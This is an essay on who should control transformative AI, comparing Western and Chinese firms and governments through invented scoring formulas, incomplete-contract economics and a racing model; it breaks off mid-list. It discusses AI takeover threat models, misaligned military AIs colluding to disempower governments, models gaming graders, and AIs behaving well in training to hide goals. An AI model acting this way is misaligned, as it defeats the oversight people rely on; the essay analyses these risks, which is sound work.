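# Who should control transformative AI: Western and Chinese firms and governments compared

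## The question and the four candidates

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. No such system exists yet, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build one (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*). Their goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. If one of these firms or a competitor succeeds, the system's controller will be whoever has the final say over what it does, who may use it and when it stops. The usual candidates are a Western firm, a Chinese firm, a Western government and the Chinese government.

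Who should control transformative AI is a current political dispute in the United States. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. He called for nationalisation, in which a state takes ownership or command of the firms. Adam Thierer had taken the opposite position in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). He argued that every technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs, and that AI is only the latest case.

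People rarely argue like this about who controls ordinary software, because each program does a limited job. If the owner of a payroll program becomes careless or greedy, only payroll suffers, and customers can buy another program. A general system would do payroll, weapons design, policing and the research behind the next AI system, so one controller's decisions would affect all of this work.

Cotra (2026) describes in *Could a company overpower nations?* how dependence on such a system could grow. AI already finds weaknesses in important software faster than people can patch them, so developers use AI to do the patching. She expects auditors to need AI against automated fraud, the public against automated propaganda, and police against intelligent drones. Eventually every country's military would depend wholly on AI for protection from everyone else's. She considers this precarious even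 if the systems follow instructions, particularly if AI begins to speed up AI research and a small lead becomes a large one. An online essay, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, goes further, suggesting that a self-improving system might give one nation a large enough lead to dictate terms to all the others. Such a lead is called a decisive strategic advantage.

These are forecasts, and today's market is different. Cotra herself says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable, so a customer who dislikes one firm's decisions can still leave. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, raise a concern about the present. Governments already see, classify and sometimes coerce people through privately built systems. Their example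 is Palantir, which sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing.

### The layers of control

"Control" covers several powers, and different actors can hold them over the same system. The table lists five of these powers and shows who holds each one over Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic released in June 2026.

| Layer | What its holder can do | Holder for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
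|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Take the profits, appoint the managers, sell the business | Anthropic's shareholders |
| Daily operation | Run the system, admit or exclude users, switch it off | Anthropic, with Amazon as its main cloud provider |
| Writing the rules | Decide what the model will help with and what it refuses | Anthropic |
| Legal power to override | Order the operator to change, restrict or stop the system | The US government |
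| Physical power to seize | Enter the buildings, take the machines, detain the staff | The US government, on its own territory |

On 12 June, days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government letter barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The letter did not order a complete shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

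Amazon had raised the alarm after its researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available to the general public again, but Mythos 5 returned only for a group of US organisations that the federal government had approved.

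Outsiders can't easily judge whether the order was justified, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic maintains that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, but it is a party to the dispute as well as a candidate controller. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Commerce Department regularly uses that law to send private letters to firms that sell chips to China, but it had never issued an order this broad. Some observers suspected a link to Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

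For the question of control, the merits matter less than the order of events. Anthropic owned the models, ran them and wrote their rules, yet one letter was enough to take them off the market, without anyone having to send police to a data centre.

A government can also get a company to comply without issuing an order. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers, which ABC News describes as a response to a request. A presidential order had just set up a nominally voluntary framework for vetting advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The essay on government control of AGI had described a similar scenario, in which officials approach the leading laboratories, ask informally to follow their progress, and probably mention the legal consequences of refusing. Its author claims no expertise in law or government, but the OpenAI case makes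 the scenario look less speculative.

The power to write the rules for using a model is an easily overlooked form of control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to paying subscribers. Organisations must apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic can rewrite these rules and so change what the public can do with the model.

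Some developers give most of these powers away by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and make the model work. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and retrain it to follow different rules, and the developer can't undo the release. Baidu, a Chinese firm, published the weights of a new model in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

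### Four candidates and some mixed forms

In practice, "a Western firm" means Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, all of which are American. The Chinese firms include Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. "A Western government" nearly always means the US government, because it has jurisdiction over the leading Western firms. The fourth candidate is the Chinese government. People disagree about how far a Chinese firm could refuse its demands, which is a reason to doubt that there are four independent candidates.

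Firms already own AI systems, run them and write their rules, while governments have the law and the police. "Government control" can therefore mean anything from an occasional veto to full nationalisation, and two people who both favour it may want very different things.

Researchers who survey opinion on the subject often add options beyond the four:

- In a public-private partnership a firm keeps running the system while the state acquires some say, for instance through shares, board seats or a veto.
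- In a multinational project several governments own or oversee the system together.
- "Nobody" is the option that most needs a definition.

A respondent who ticks "nobody" may want no one to build the system or may prefer to be governed by AI, and these are very different positions. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, want governments to build the legal and technical means to stop frontier development everywhere, and eventually to use them. The blogger thezvi argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most leaders of AI firms don't want AI systems to take charge, but that their firms have no worked-out alternative. He knows of only one plan that would avoid this outcome without being at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, which is itself a candidate,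 has also come out against a "handover" of society to AI, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

### Trusting, preferring and choosing a regulator

Three questions often get mixed up in this debate.

Answering *Whom do you trust?* means judging each candidate separately against some standard, such as whether it would use the system responsibly, and all four can fail.

The question *Whom do you prefer among those available?* calls for a comparison, so it can be answered even if every candidate fails the trust question. Someone who rates the four candidates 3, 2, 2 and 1 out of 10 for trustworthiness distrusts them all but still has a favourite. The essay on government control, for example, describes the prospect as alarming but says it may be "the best of a bad set of options". The answer also depends on which options are available. Adding "nobody builds it" may push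 the favourite into second place without making it any less trustworthy.

*Who should regulate?* A regulator sets limits on a system that someone else runs. Anthropic plainly intends to keep running its own models, but it says government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. It objected to the June order, saying that the order did not follow such a process. A member of the public can likewise want a firm to build the system and a government agency to regulate the firm.

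Poll results are easy to misread if we confuse these questions. If most people distrust AI firms, it doesn't follow that they would prefer a government to own the technology, and a large majority can support regulation even when a large majority opposes nationalisation.

### Alignment, and why a controller's caution matters

All of this assumes that the controller can control the system. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its controller gives it. Developers can't write those aims directly into a modern model, so they train it, in part by rewarding answers that a human or automated grader scores highly. The model may then learn to produce whatever scores well instead of what the developer meant. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* gives one experienced user's impression of this problem in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra: the model solves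 extremely hard problems and is very good at pleasing an AI grader, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Anthropic says its own model, Fable 5.2, did as well as or better than its recent models on most alignment measures.

If alignment fails badly in a very capable system, no controller gets what it wants. Cotra describes a case in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries are both misaligned and cooperate to disempower both governments, which they could do without sharing a goal. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, judge the risk of losing control to be equally high under a US government project and under lightly regulated private development. If they are right, the choice between firm and state makes little difference to someone who expects alignment to fail.

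A small formula makes the trade-off explicit. Let $p_i$ be the chance that controller $i$ keeps the system aligned, $V_i$ the value to the observer of what controller $i$ would then do with it, and $L$ the value of the outcome if alignment fails, which is the same whoever was in charge. The expected value of choosing $i$ is

$$p_i V_i + (1-p_i)L = L + p_i\,(V_i - L).$$

As an invented example with $L=0$, a controller whose aims the observer likes ($V=100$) but who rushes ($p=0.5$) scores 50, while one with less attractive aims ($V=80$) who tests longer and is willing to stop ($p=0.7$) scores 56. When failure would be far worse than any controller's success, differences in aims matter much less than differences in caution. This reasoning fails for an observer who thinks some candidate's success would be worse than failure, because that candidate's competence then counts against it.

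### AI systems in late 2026 and who builds them

Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 then led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, with a score of 65. This narrow lead depends on the model's most expensive setting. At the next setting down, thezvi finds the leading models tied at 62.

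The distance to the Chinese firms is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 59 on that index and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 32. But V4.1 Flash costs about a thirteenth as much per task, and the same article puts another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ahead of Carbon on knowledge work. A gap measured in time may be more informative. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, the best open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its weights) matches the top closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity. Chinese firms make many of the strong open-weight models, though some Chinese models, such as Qwen4-Max, are closed.

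None of these systems is AGI in the sense used here, though some of what they do is remarkable. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, starting from an empty folder, coordinated over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. Epoch AI's tests are closer to an ordinary job. In October it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on tests of the newer models. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped its capability index. Epoch is a small research institute, so its work is a narrow sample of human jobs, but these tasks test the definition of AGI more directly than a composite score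 does.

Firms developed every model in these comparisons. The US government's role has been to screen and restrict models. Besides its dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI, it worked with Google to test Gemini 4 Carbon before release, and Google offered the model to cyber defenders first.

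## How values, trust and assumed objectives decide the ranking

Two people can agree on every known fact about the four candidates and still rank them in opposite orders. The earlier formula multiplied the chance that a controller keeps its system aligned by the value of what the controller would then do with it. That value depends heavily on whether courts, voters, rivals or a board can still stop the controller, so it makes sense to split it in two:

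$$\text{score} = s \times \bigl(k \times B + (1-k) \times U\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the controller keeps the system safe, and $k$ is the chance that the checks on the controller hold. $B$ is the value, from 0 to 100, that the observer puts on the outcome if the checks hold, and $U$ is the value if they fail. If alignment fails, the value is zero. The formula and its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the inputs.

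Suppose an observer is choosing between a Western firm and a Western government. She thinks the government would be more careful ($s=0.8$ against 0.7) and faces stronger checks ($k=0.7$ against 0.6). She expects equally good results from both while the checks hold ($B=80$). Without checks, she fears the government far more ($U=10$ against 40) because it has an army and police force. The firm scores $0.7 \times (0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 40) = 44.8$ and the government scores $0.8 \times (0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 10) = 47.2$.

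| Inputs | Firm | Government | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting inputs | 44.8 | 47.2 | Government |
| Less trust in the government's checks ($k$ falls to 0.6) | 44.8 | 41.6 | Firm |
| The same, and an unchecked firm rated at 10 | 36.4 | 41.6 | Government |
| The same, but with the unchecked firm back at 40 and a checked firm's outcome rated at 60 | 36.4 | 41.6 | Government |

In the second row she has lost some trust, perhaps after watching a president ignore a court. In the third she has come to think that unaccountable private rule is as bad as unaccountable state rule, though she has learned nothing new about firms. In the last row her values are the same as at the start, but she assumes a different objective for the firm. She now expects it to squeeze its customers for money instead of spreading the benefits.

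The last two rows give identical scores, so we can't tell from her final ranking which change she made. This matters to anyone who wants to persuade her, because evidence about how firms behave could reverse the change in the last row but has little bearing on the change in the third row.

The government's lead is also fragile and disappears once $k$ falls below about 0.66. Each drop of 0.1 in $k$ lowers the government's score by 5.6 points and the firm's by only 2.8, because the loss is proportional to $s \times (B-U)$ and the gap between good and bad outcomes is larger for the government. So the more people fear an unchecked state, the more their ranking depends on how well they think its courts and elections work.

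### The value judgements behind B and U

Concern for liberty often turns people against government control. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei imagines an AI system that reads the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the firms that could control transformative AI. Someone who fears such surveillance most will rate an unchecked government near zero. But concern for liberty can also count against firms. Amodei also says that AI companies could use their products to brainwash their users, and someone who regards a private monopoly as a kind of ruler will rate an unchecked firm just as low.

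Equality has more effect on $B$. A firm can obey every law and still send most of the gains to its shareholders, so an egalitarian might rate its checked outcome at 60 where a libertarian gives it 80. It also matters whether the observer means equality within a country or across the world. A government that taxed an AI boom heavily could reduce inequality among its own citizens while the gap between them and people abroad grew.

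National loyalty can reverse a ranking even when people agree on the probabilities. Suppose an American and a Chinese observer assign the same $s$ and $k$ to both governments, but each puts a higher value on outcomes in which their own country leads. They will prefer different controllers, and evidence about safety or courts need not change either one's mind. Surveys of AI researchers find that rankings vary with the respondent's background.

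Someone who counts all people alike has less reason to take either side. Roughly four in five people live in neither the United States nor China, so such a person mainly cares how each controller would treat outsiders. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, finds a government-led project more attractive if the first project might become a world government. It compares forms of rule by the number of people they represent. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one. On this view, avoiding one-person rule matters much more than widening a democratic coalition. But the argument is about diversity of moral views, so it offers little to a Nigerian or an Indian who wants a vote because the decisions will affect her.

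Concern for future people makes $U$ weigh more, because bad rule might never end. Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 essay by Holden Karnofsky, suggests that a totalitarian regime could use digital people (people whose minds run on computers) to entrench itself permanently. The same concern can also lower $B$. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best achievable one. William MacAskill, a co-author, puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it might be. On a scale where 100 is the best achievable future, even a well-checked controller might deserve a $B$ nearer 10 than 80.

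An observer's attitude to risk affects how she combines the outcomes. With the starting inputs, the government has a 56% chance of an outcome worth 80, a 24% chance of one worth 10 and a 20% chance of zero. The firm has a 42% chance of 80, a 28% chance of 40 and a 30% chance of zero. The government is better on average, but it has a 44% chance of an outcome worth 10 or less, against 30% for the firm. An observer who mainly wants to avoid disaster would choose the firm. If she counts only misaligned AI as a disaster, she would choose the government, which has the lower chance of zero.

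### What people assume each controller wants

An observer estimating $B$ and $U$ also has to guess what the controller would use the system for. Most people assume each candidate has a single motive.

Firms are usually assumed to pursue profit, which would lead them to build AI that pleases paying customers and to care little about harm to anyone else. They don't always act that way. For example, Amodei says Anthropic's filters against bioweapon requests add close to 5% to the cost of answering users on some models. A firm that cared only about this quarter's earnings would switch them off, though a firm might keep them to protect its reputation. Amodei also worries that competitors could save money by removing their filters, so firms may still put profit first.

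Firms prefer to describe themselves as having a mission. Anthropic says its mission is to ensure that humanity navigates the transition to transformative AI safely and beneficially. An observer who believes this will raise $B$, but the statement is a candidate's description of itself and doesn't settle how the firm will pursue the goal. In the same document, Anthropic supports export controls and other measures to give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, which it says would avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race with China. An observer who expects the firm to slow down because of its stated mission could therefore be badly wrong.

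People usually assume that governments pursue national power, and they often make the mistake of treating a government as one mind. The American president, Congress, the courts, the armed forces and the agencies want different things, and some of them can block the others. These internal conflicts are a large part of what $k$ measures, so treating the state as a single power-seeker in effect sets $k$ to zero before any calculation. Assuming that the state simply serves the public interest is also a mistake, because officials have careers to protect and donors to please. Even governments that want power can agree on some things. Amodei doubts that most kinds of international cooperation on AI will work, but he thinks restraint on bioweapons has a chance because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks.

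Observers usually attribute the aim of regime survival to the Chinese government. A government with this aim is likely to use censorship and surveillance, which lower both $B$ and $U$ for anyone who values liberty. The aim could also raise $s$, since a ruling party that fears losing power has a good reason not to build a system it can't control. Elected leaders also want to stay in office, so the aim isn't unique to one-party states.

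Elected leaders normally differ from other leaders in that they need votes. They can be expected to care about jobs, prices and visible accidents, and much less about foreigners and future people, who can't vote. Forethought says that future people make up most of the beings with moral status. A government that could use AI to manipulate opinion, or to ignore a lost election, would also no longer need to please voters, so the need for votes can't support an optimistic $U$.

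### How much the controller's identity matters

In the starting example, the government wins only because the observer thinks it is safer. If she gave both candidates the same $s$, the firm would win. Its lead would grow with how likely she thought alignment was to succeed, from a negligible 0.25 points if $s$ were 0.05 for both to 4.75 points if it were 0.95.

People who work on AI risk disagree widely about how much harm alignment problems will do. Karnofsky's essay cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents saw less than a 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, others saw more than a 95% chance, and the rest were spread in between. The survey is old and small, but it helps explain why experts comparing the same candidates can disagree about whether the choice matters.

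Karnofsky distinguishes people in a "competition" frame, who focus on who will build transformative AI first, from people in a "caution" frame, who focus on how carefully anyone will build it. Their aims often conflict: the first group may want to speed up a favoured country or firm, which is one of the main things the second group wants to avoid. Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but fears that people overrate competition, because helping the good guys win is more exciting than preventing an impersonal accident and points towards lucrative work. He also thinks people are overconfident about who the good guys are. He can't name any government he feels great about when he asks which are least likely to use the technology to entrench one group's dominance.

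Amodei is much more willing to rank the candidates. His list of those whose misuse of AI to seize power worries him runs, from most to least severe:

1. the Chinese Communist Party
2. democracies that are competitive in AI
3. non-democratic countries with large data centres
4. AI companies

Amodei admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to make such a list. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Amodei ranks democracies as a greater danger than AI companies, yet he wants democracies to have the AI tools needed to defeat autocracies, so his list is not an order of preference. His criteria are access to AI, existing political power and a history of repression, all of which bear on $k$ and $U$. None of them measures $s$, so a company could come last on his list and still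 be the candidate most likely to rush out an unsafe system.

On an optimistic view, the controller's identity also matters little, because anyone with enough time and superintelligent advice would work out what is truly good and want to bring it about. Then $U$ would be close to $B$, and even a global dictator might do well. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* held this view.

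The essay rejects the idea for several reasons. People now agree about goods such as health and wealth largely because they are useful for almost any purpose. With much better technology, people could pursue their final aims directly, and a life designed for maximum pleasure would look very different from one designed to satisfy preferences. People also conform under pressure. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation and the church gave up polygamy. Humanity has also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may diverge with more of it, just as two people who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. AI advisers could correct factual errors and bad logic without making people with different starting values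 agree.

I know of no way to test these claims on anyone with that kind of power, but the point about pressure seems especially relevant here because a controller with a decisive strategic advantage would face hardly any.

A strong belief that the controller matters can make the outcome worse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between $n$ teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system is safe with probability $s$. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe system, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival builds a safe system, where $e$ is the teams' enmity. At $e=0$ they don't care who wins, and at $e=1$ they consider a rival's safe system as bad as a disaster.

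Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $s \times e$. But the team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

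$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n},$$

with a maximum of 1. For two teams and $\mu=1$, full enmity gives a safety level of 0.5, while halving the enmity gives complete safety. For five teams the figures are 0.2 and 0.4. When the teams do know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by $e$, again up to 1, so a bigger lead allows more caution.

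This theoretical model assumes that all teams are equally hostile and can speed up only by taking risks. Real firms and governments are more complicated, but the mechanism requires only that caution slows teams down and that they hate to lose. In this model, an American who persuades her government that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction also lowers the chance that an American system will be safe.

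### Rule by a few people or by a misaligned AI

The scoring formula sets failed alignment at zero and allows no lower score, so it assumes that no human controller could be worse than a misaligned AI. Tom Davidson questions this assumption in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note published by Forethought. He compares an AI system that seizes power with a person or small group that uses AI to do so, and leans towards thinking the AI takeover less bad.

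Davidson first argues that he expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, and ordinary life still does, because nobody can see people's thoughts or watch them constantly. Developers can monitor an AI system far more closely and use much of its training to reward kindness and honesty.

But the average AI doesn't seize power, so he has to compare only the AIs and humans that do. Uncertainty counts against AI in this comparison, because its values could turn out much stranger than any person's. In an invented example, scores for human values follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and scores for AI values follow one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 30. If only those scoring below 30 seize power, the humans who do so average about 26 and the AIs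 about 14, even though the average AI scores higher than the average human.

Davidson thinks, however, that whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its long-term goals are than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it decent goals. He worries more about which humans would seize power, because people willing to take over the world are more likely to be narcissistic or callous. Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of a takeover to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though a ruler who followed AI advice could make as few.

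Davidson himself acknowledges that future systems may get most of their later training from automated tasks that reward productivity, with only a small share devoted to kindness and honesty. This is a serious weakness in his argument, because such a system might fill the future with activity that has almost no value to people.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* criticised that weakness. One thought the argument was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because hard alignment makes an AI takeover more likely and the values of the AI that takes over worse. Another objected that a clever enough AI would behave perfectly in training whatever its goals, so the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence about their goals. I think this is the most damaging objection, because Davidson's argument starts from that behaviour.

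The other main dispute was about extinction. One commenter argued that almost no competent person wants humanity extinct, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals might well cause it. A second replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, but a dictator who could replace people with machines might kill nearly everyone. The first answered that the survivors could someday recover from even a terrible regime. Others thought that living under a sadistic ruler could be worse than extinction. An observer's position on this dispute depends as much on values as on forecasts.

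The two kinds of takeover also overlap. A human usurper would see, decide and act largely through AI systems, and an AI would begin its takeover inside a human organisation. A person planning a coup would have to give AI systems great power and hide them from colleagues who might object, which would give a misaligned system a chance to take over. This complicates the argument that human takeover is the lesser risk. If human takeover destroyed a tenth of the future's value and AI takeover destroyed all of it, a certain human takeover would be no worse than a 10% chance of AI takeover, and a pessimist about alignment might welcome a human dictator who ended the race.

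If Davidson is right, $U$ can be negative. With the government's starting inputs, a successfully aligned system would be worse than a misaligned one only if $U$ fell below about −187. Below that threshold, greater competence would make the controller a worse choice. The threshold rises to −80 for an observer who gives the checks only an even chance of holding.

### Inputs that change together

The worked example changed one input at a time, but in practice the inputs affect one another. The most troubling link is between $s$ and $k$. Amodei points out that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there is often a limit to how inhumane those people are willing to be. An obedient AI system might have no such limit. If better alignment means only that the system does what its controller wants, it can therefore weaken a check on the controller. If the government's $s$ rose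 from 0.8 to 0.9 while its $k$ fell from 0.7 to 0.6, its score would fall from 47.2 to 46.8, even though the system was safer.

The candidates' inputs are also linked to each other. The government is one of the main checks on a firm, so an observer who loses trust in the government should probably lower the firm's $k$ too. If the state might seize the firm's system, the firm's $U$ should move closer to the government's.

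A controller's aims may also change once it has power. Firms must please customers, investors and regulators, and governments must worry about elections, revolts or foreign armies. Good behaviour under these pressures is weak evidence of how either would behave without them. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought suggests that a chief executive could outwit, collude with or ignore the board after building AGI. The change could also be for the better. Davidson observes that some people behave badly because it helps them get ahead, and a ruler who already has everything would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

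One precaution is to give nobody permanent control. Forethought proposes running any project to build AGI under an interim arrangement that its members must renegotiate after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. By then the members would know more about the controller, and could ask AI to help design the next arrangement. But a controller that is no longer constrained by its checks by the deadline could refuse to renegotiate.

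## Arguments for firms and for governments

National loyalty matters much less in a comparison between an American firm and the American government, because the same country leads either way. The choice is then between a private owner and a public one. Economists have studied a smaller version of this choice, which is whether a government should run its own prisons, schools and rubbish trucks or pay a company to do it.

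### What a contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Proper Scope of Government* that if a government could specify in a contract everything it wanted from a prison, it would get the same prison from a contractor as from its own staff. But nobody can foresee every situation, and the owner decides what happens in situations the contract doesn't cover. Economists call this power residual control.

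In their model, a manager can put effort into two things that the contract doesn't cover. He can look for ways to cut costs, such as hiring cheaper guards, which also lowers quality. He can also look for ways to improve quality. If $x$ is his effort on costs and $y$ his effort on quality, cost-cutting saves $c(x)$ and does damage $d(x)$, while the improvements are worth $q(y)$. Society would want him to maximise

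$$c(x) - d(x) + q(y) - x - y.$$

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, so he keeps the savings while the public suffers the damage. He can't charge for better quality unless the government agrees to pay, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. He therefore maximises

$$c(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}q(y) - x - y.$$

A public manager needs approval for any change, so the government weighs the damage before it agrees. But he receives only part of the gain, and he receives even less if the government could carry out his ideas under someone else. With $\lambda$ running from 0 for a fully replaceable manager to 1 for an irreplaceable one, he maximises

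$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\bigl(c(x) - d(x) + q(y)\bigr) - x - y.$$

In this model, the private owner cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. The public manager does too little of both, and never does more to improve quality than the private owner would. Private provision is always cheaper, but its quality can be higher or lower than that of public provision.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the better form changes. I set $c(x)=20\sqrt{x}$, made the damage a fixed share of the savings, and set $q(y)=20a\sqrt{y}$, where a larger $a$ means more room for improving quality. The last two columns give the total gain to society.

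| Damage as a share of savings | Room for improvement ($a$) | Public manager's $\lambda$ | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 155 | 79 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 | −5 | 44 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.5 | 220 | 175 |
| 90% | 2 | 1 | 220 | 301 |

Private ownership is clearly better when cutting costs does little harm, as in rubbish collection. Public ownership is better when lost quality offsets almost all of the savings, unless there is a lot of room for improvement and public employees have little reason to pursue it.

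Hart and colleagues think prisons probably resemble the second row, though they admit the evidence is thin. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper. In a 15-month comparison in Tennessee, one private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons, but the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. In New Jersey, a company made a very low bid and won a contract to run a detention centre. The contract's wording let it hire people who had guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

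The model assumes that governments can replace their managers more easily than they can replace contractors. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* drops this assumption and still finds weak incentives in the public sector. It attributes these to public managers' lack of control rights and to the softer budget limits they face. If that is right, giving public managers more job security wouldn't be enough to make them innovate.

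Competition can change the result, because an owner who lets quality fall loses money if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues expect competition to work well for schools but less well for hospitals, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has skimped on their care.

The basic model also assumes an honest government. A corrupt politician privatises too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a prison than a warden will pay for a job he could lose at any time. A politician who rewards public-sector unions for their votes privatises too little.

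### Safety as the missing clause

Hart and colleagues don't discuss AI, so applying their argument to it is my own inference. The argument covers regulation as well as purchasing, because they treat a regulation as another kind of incomplete contract.

Some safety requirements are easy to write down. A government can require a model to pass a named test before release, much as it can require a missile to meet a performance target. Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers partly because good specifications limit the damage from cost-cutting, and partly because innovation in weapons is very important.

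Much of AI safety is hard to specify in rules. No rule can fix in advance how many weeks a developer should spend investigating a test result nobody has seen before, or how worried its engineers should be before they stop a training run. Even a specified test can mislead if the model has learned to produce the results its graders want. American prison accreditors had a similar difficulty. Their standards typically required a prison to have written rules on a subject but usually left the content to the prison.

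If safety is the quality that the contract leaves out, cost-cutting could do great damage. A firm that skips a month of testing saves money and gets to market sooner, while everyone shares the risk. This favours the government. But alignment is also an unsolved research problem with a lot of room for improvement, which favours the owner with the stronger incentive to innovate. AI then belongs in the bottom half of the table, where the answer depends on whether a state laboratory could motivate its researchers to do their best work.

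Competition does little to make AI models safer. Customers can tell whether a model writes good code, but they can't easily detect hidden flaws, and many victims of an accident might not be customers.

One objection is that this government has no rivals, and a real one in a race with China might also skip the month of testing. A defender of state control can reply that officials at least have to answer for an accident at home, whereas a firm's owners may lose no more than their investment. But voters would have to learn about the danger and be able to punish the officials responsible, which secrecy would make difficult.

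Hart and colleagues' argument about armed forces may fit transformative AI better than the prison example does. A company that owned the country's nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government paid a huge sum. A general could make the same threat, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion alone, while it would have to wait for a company to clearly breach its contract, which might be too late.

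The order against Anthropic in June 2026 weakens this argument, because the US government acted against a private firm within days and without waiting for a breach of contract. Legal powers can therefore give a state some of an owner's ability to act early. These powers would be less reassuring if the state already depended on the firm's system for its own defence.

### A project that could become a world government

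Forethought considers a more extreme possibility in *AGI and World Government*, the January 2026 note on forms of rule discussed earlier. The argument has four steps:

1. Even if alignment works, a project has to decide whose instructions its AGI will ultimately follow. The most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and the systems that come after it.
2. If AGI speeds up AI research enough, superintelligence could follow quickly. Forethought calls this an intelligence explosion. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up.
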